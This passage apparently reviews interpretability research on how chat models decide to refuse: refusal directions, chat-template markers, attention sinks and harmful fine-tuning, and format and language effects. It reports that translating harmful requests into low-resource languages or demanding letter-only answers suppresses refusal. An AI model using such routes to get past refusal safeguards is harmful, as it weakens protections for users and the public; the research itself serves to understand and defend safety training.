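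Whether a model refuses depends on where its activations lie relative to the threshold at which later layers start to produce a refusal. If the model with averages of 5 and 1 refuses above 3, and the model with averages of 45 and 41 refuses above 43, the two behave identically. The second model has a much larger constant along the refusal direction, but this has no effect on its decisions because its threshold is higher by the same amount. A constant would be responsible for refusals only if it shifted activations relative to the threshold. For example, if fine-tuning added 3 to every activation in the first model and left the threshold at 3, the averages would be 8 and 4, and the model would typically refuse both kinds of request.

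The affine formula doesn't test for such a constant, because it leaves the constant in place. In the toy refusal score, a harmless request with a known answer scores 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. If the harmless requests in an experiment are mostly of this kind, moving all requests to the harmless average gives each a score of about −1.5, which still includes the 1.5. The toy model would then answer every request, even though its constant is unchanged. Like mean ablation, the method changes only what varies between the two sets of requests.

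Comparing a chat model with its base model could reveal more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues showing that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, though less reliably than chat models. The cited work also shows that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model. Chat training therefore probably strengthens something already present in the base model. It could add a constant that moves all requests toward refusal, or it could make the model respond more strongly to signs of harm. The direction's transfer is compatible with both.

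### The markers before the reply

The chat template may contribute a constant part of refusal. Marshall and colleagues took their averages at the last token of chat-formatted prompts, so their m₀ includes whatever the template contributes to every chat. They did not separate this contribution from constants that are also present in ordinary text.

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the markers between the user's message and the model's reply in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They ignored the markers before the message, which can't contain information about it. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens.

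They first measured how much attention the last position in the prompt gives to the message and how much it gives to the closing markers. For each head and each of the two regions, they calculated

attention shift = average attention on harmful requests − average attention on harmless requests.

In all six models, many heads moved attention from the message to the markers when the request was harmful. This suggests that the markers hold something that influences whether the model refuses, although attention weights alone don't show what a head reads or whether it affects the output.

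Leong and colleagues found more direct evidence using activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request and replaced some of its activations with those from the paired harmless request, either in the message or at the template markers. The replacement affected the model's decision more at the markers. They conclude that safety training has made refusal depend too heavily on the template.

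The experiment shows that models make an input-dependent decision at a fixed place. It is not evidence for a constant, even though the markers are the same tokens in every chat. Patching cancels constants, so the experiment measured only the information about the request that attention had carried into the markers' states.

Other findings support this reading. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model can still represent a request as harmful after something has suppressed the refusal. Leong and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect harmfulness at the markers. In certain layers, they also recognized harmful content in the model's own replies. Using these classifiers to correct the model's state while it wrote substantially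 reduced the success of attacks meant to bypass refusal. Information about harm is thus also present outside the markers, even if models normally rely on it most at the markers.

The markers could still make a constant contribution through attention. Because the token is always the same, part of its query is the same in every chat. That part could make a head attend to harmful content in the user's message, much as the query-side bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to make some heads attend to correct answers. Refusal would then depend on a constant, but the constant would lead to a refusal only when the head detected such content. Leong and colleagues did not test this, and their patching method would have cancelled the fixed part of the query.

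### Attention sinks and harmful fine-tuning

Attention sinks are another possible source of a constant offset, since a head that attends mostly to the first token adds that token's nearly constant value vector to the residual stream. The most detailed study of sinks and safety is *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which examines the effects of fine-tuning a chat model on data that includes harmful examples.

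For each head, they measured the average attention that other tokens give to the sink. They call this the "sink value", but it is an attention weight and has nothing to do with the sink's value vector. They measured it on harmful prompts followed by harmful answers and on harmful prompts followed by refusals, and defined

sink divergence = sink attention with harmful answers − sink attention with refusals.

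A head with positive divergence attends to the sink more when the text contains a harmful answer. About half of the heads in the model studied had positive divergence and half had negative.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct with different shares of harmful data. With Lisa, an existing defense against such data, the number of heads with positive divergence rose from 553 to 580 of the model's 1,024 (54 to 57 percent) as the harmful share rose from zero to half. The model also gave more harmful replies as that share rose. Both trends could result from the model learning to produce harmful answers, even if the heads that changed sign did not cause the harmful replies.

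An ablation would have helped settle this, but the paper reports its result inconsistently. According to a heading and a figure caption, disabling heads with positive divergence makes the model less harmful. According to the text below the heading, it makes the model more harmful, yet the conclusion drawn there fits the heading instead. The ablation supports neither claim until someone clarifies the result or repeats the experiment.

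Better evidence comes from a defense based on the measure. During fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

λ × average over heads of max(sink divergence, 0),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes heads toward negative divergence, and more than 96 percent of them moved in that direction. The table gives the percentage of replies to new malicious requests that a classifier judged unsafe. The fine-tuning data consisted of 1,000 examples, one tenth of them harmful and the rest grade-school mathematics.

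| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of six other defenses | Sink penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

Accuracy on the mathematics problems was within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning for Gemma and Qwen and almost four points higher for Llama, so the models did not become safer by losing their ability to learn the task.

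The defense works, but not necessarily because of sinks. Calculating the penalty requires running the model on harmful answers and refusals throughout training, and training with the penalty pushes the model to treat the two differently. This may amount to extra safety training. Consistent with this, the penalty also lowered Llama's unsafe share from 15.1 to 5.5 percent when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples. The paper doesn't test a penalty based on attention to some other token, which would have been a useful comparison.

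A stronger penalty did not always make the model safer. Increasing λ from 300 to 500 raised Qwen's unsafe share from 11.3 to 22.2 percent and reduced its accuracy in mathematics, but slightly lowered Llama's unsafe share.

Liu and colleagues also didn't measure the constant itself, which is each sink's value vector. They measured only the attention that scales it, so we don't know whether these vectors point toward refusal, away from it or in an unrelated direction.

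*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* does report a link between sink tokens and the refusal direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

If a single constant caused refusal, we might expect all refusals to look alike inside the model. Joad and colleagues computed separate refusal directions for 11 categories of request. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one consists of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

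In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to the directions for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose study *Minionese* also summarizes, similarly found families of directions that can control refusal.

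These similarities are consistent with a large common component. If each direction were the sum of one shared vector and an unrelated vector of equal length, every pair would have a similarity of 0.5. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because ten of the 11 categories use the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, and anything unusual about that pool affects all ten directions.

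Joad and colleagues then added each direction to three chat models. They tested each model on 100 requests it should refuse and 100 it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. The table covers five of the categories. Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused, first among those the model should refuse and then among those it should answer.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
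|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |

Most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues describe them as a single control over how often a model refuses, while the choice of direction affects how it refuses. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The claim of a single control is somewhat too strong. The direction for incomplete requests had no overall effect on Qwen's refusal rate, and the other directions look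 alike partly because a refusal rate can't exceed 100 percent.

The experiment shows that a fixed vector is enough to make a model refuse, but such a vector can't explain normal refusal. A useful chat model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, whereas the added vectors increased refusal of both, and overall accuracy stayed near 50 percent. As in the toy refusal score, a constant can affect how cautious a model is overall, but distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones requires information from the request.

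Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues similarly found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with more specialized features for particular styles and subjects. The shared core is much less active when the model answers, so it isn't a constant offset.

Their search could not have found a constant, because it ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A feature that is active in every chat, like the hidden-goal feature in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, would score zero.

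### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes its text but not its meaning, the chat markers or any of the model's parameters. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 other languages and measured how often chat models complied.

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
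|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The refusal directions for the different languages were nearly parallel, and a direction from one language also controlled refusal in the others. But outside English, the models often failed to separate harmful requests from harmless ones along that direction. The models evidently have a single axis for refusal in all these languages, but how far a harmful request moves them along it depends on the language.

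This is evidence that models don't refuse harmful requests by default. The toy model refuses any request that triggers neither signal. If real models worked this way, they would refuse more often in a language they understand poorly, because they would recognize neither the harm nor a known answer. Instead, they refused far less often. When these models don't recognize a request as harmful, they seem to answer it.

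The compliance rates may be too high for some languages, because Wang and colleagues translated the replies back into English and labeled them with a classifier, which could count a confused reply as compliance if it never declined. In that case the models would be less dangerous than the table suggests, but they still did not refuse by default.

### The same question in another format

The required form of the answer also affects refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both with its answer options and as an open-ended question without them. Llama often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice accuracy was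 about the same on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused.

The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. Llama began 99.5 percent of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7 percent of its other answers. For questions that it usually refused in open-ended form, adding the letter-only instruction to the multiple-choice version lowered the probability of "I" as the first token from about 50 to 5 percent. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

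This drop doesn't prove that the refusal signal weakened, because the softmax makes all token probabilities sum to one. If the instruction raises the letters' combined probability to 90 percent and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability of "I" still falls from 50 to 5 percent.

The activations are more informative. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and its refusal direction, again for questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. They describe it as about three times lower in the multiple-choice format. That comparison treats zero as the neutral point, but under the affine account the neutral point may not be zero. The last column of the table instead shows how far each value lies from the harmless average, as a share of the distance between the harmless and harmful averages. These shares are approximate because cosine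 similarity also depends on the length of the activation.

| Input | Similarity to refusal direction | Distance from harmless to harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comparison requests | 0.03 | 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.035–0.038 | 2–3% |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 | 26–29% |
| Harmful comparison requests | 0.34 | 100% |

On this scale, the formats differ by a factor of about ten, and the multiple-choice questions are almost indistinguishable from harmless requests. The multiple-choice format therefore weakens the refusal signal before the model chooses its first word, so competition among the tokens is only part of the explanation.

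The researchers then disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77 to about 65 percent, and that of "I" rose from under 1 to about 5 percent. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The results were similar whether they set the heads' outputs to zero or to their averages on open-ended questions, so the effect seems to come from what the heads do when the model has to choose a letter, rather than from removing a constant in those heads.

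The results were weaker in Qwen3-8B. The instruction to answer with a letter had a similar effect on its output, but the difference in similarity to the refusal direction was small and noisy, with only 67 refused questions to study. Disabling the corresponding heads did not restore refusal.

Both formats used the same chat template, so a constant tied to the markers was present whether Llama refused or not. That constant may contribute to refusal, but it can't be sufficient. Chat training also doesn't seem to add a uniform push toward declining. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study by Góral and colleagues (2025) that used multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Chat models tended to pick a wrong answer, while base models abstained more readily. The questions tested reasoning rather than safety, but a constant that favored every kind of refusal should have made the chat models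 abstain more readily than the base models.

### Has anyone moved only the constants?

All these experiments change activations within a chat model or compare its responses to different inputs. No published study appears to have copied only the bias parameters, or only the value vectors of the attention sinks, from a chat model to its base model and then measured refusal.

The closest studies do not establish whether refusal depends on a constant. Sinii and colleagues trained only fixed vectors, but for mathematics, not refusal. Shi and colleagues reduced excessive refusals by changing the first token's input, but this also altered the layer's attention weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) adds a steering vector to models that lost some of their safety through fine-tuning. Such a vector can restore refusals by compensating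 for a weaker response to harmful requests, even if fine-tuning never removed a constant.
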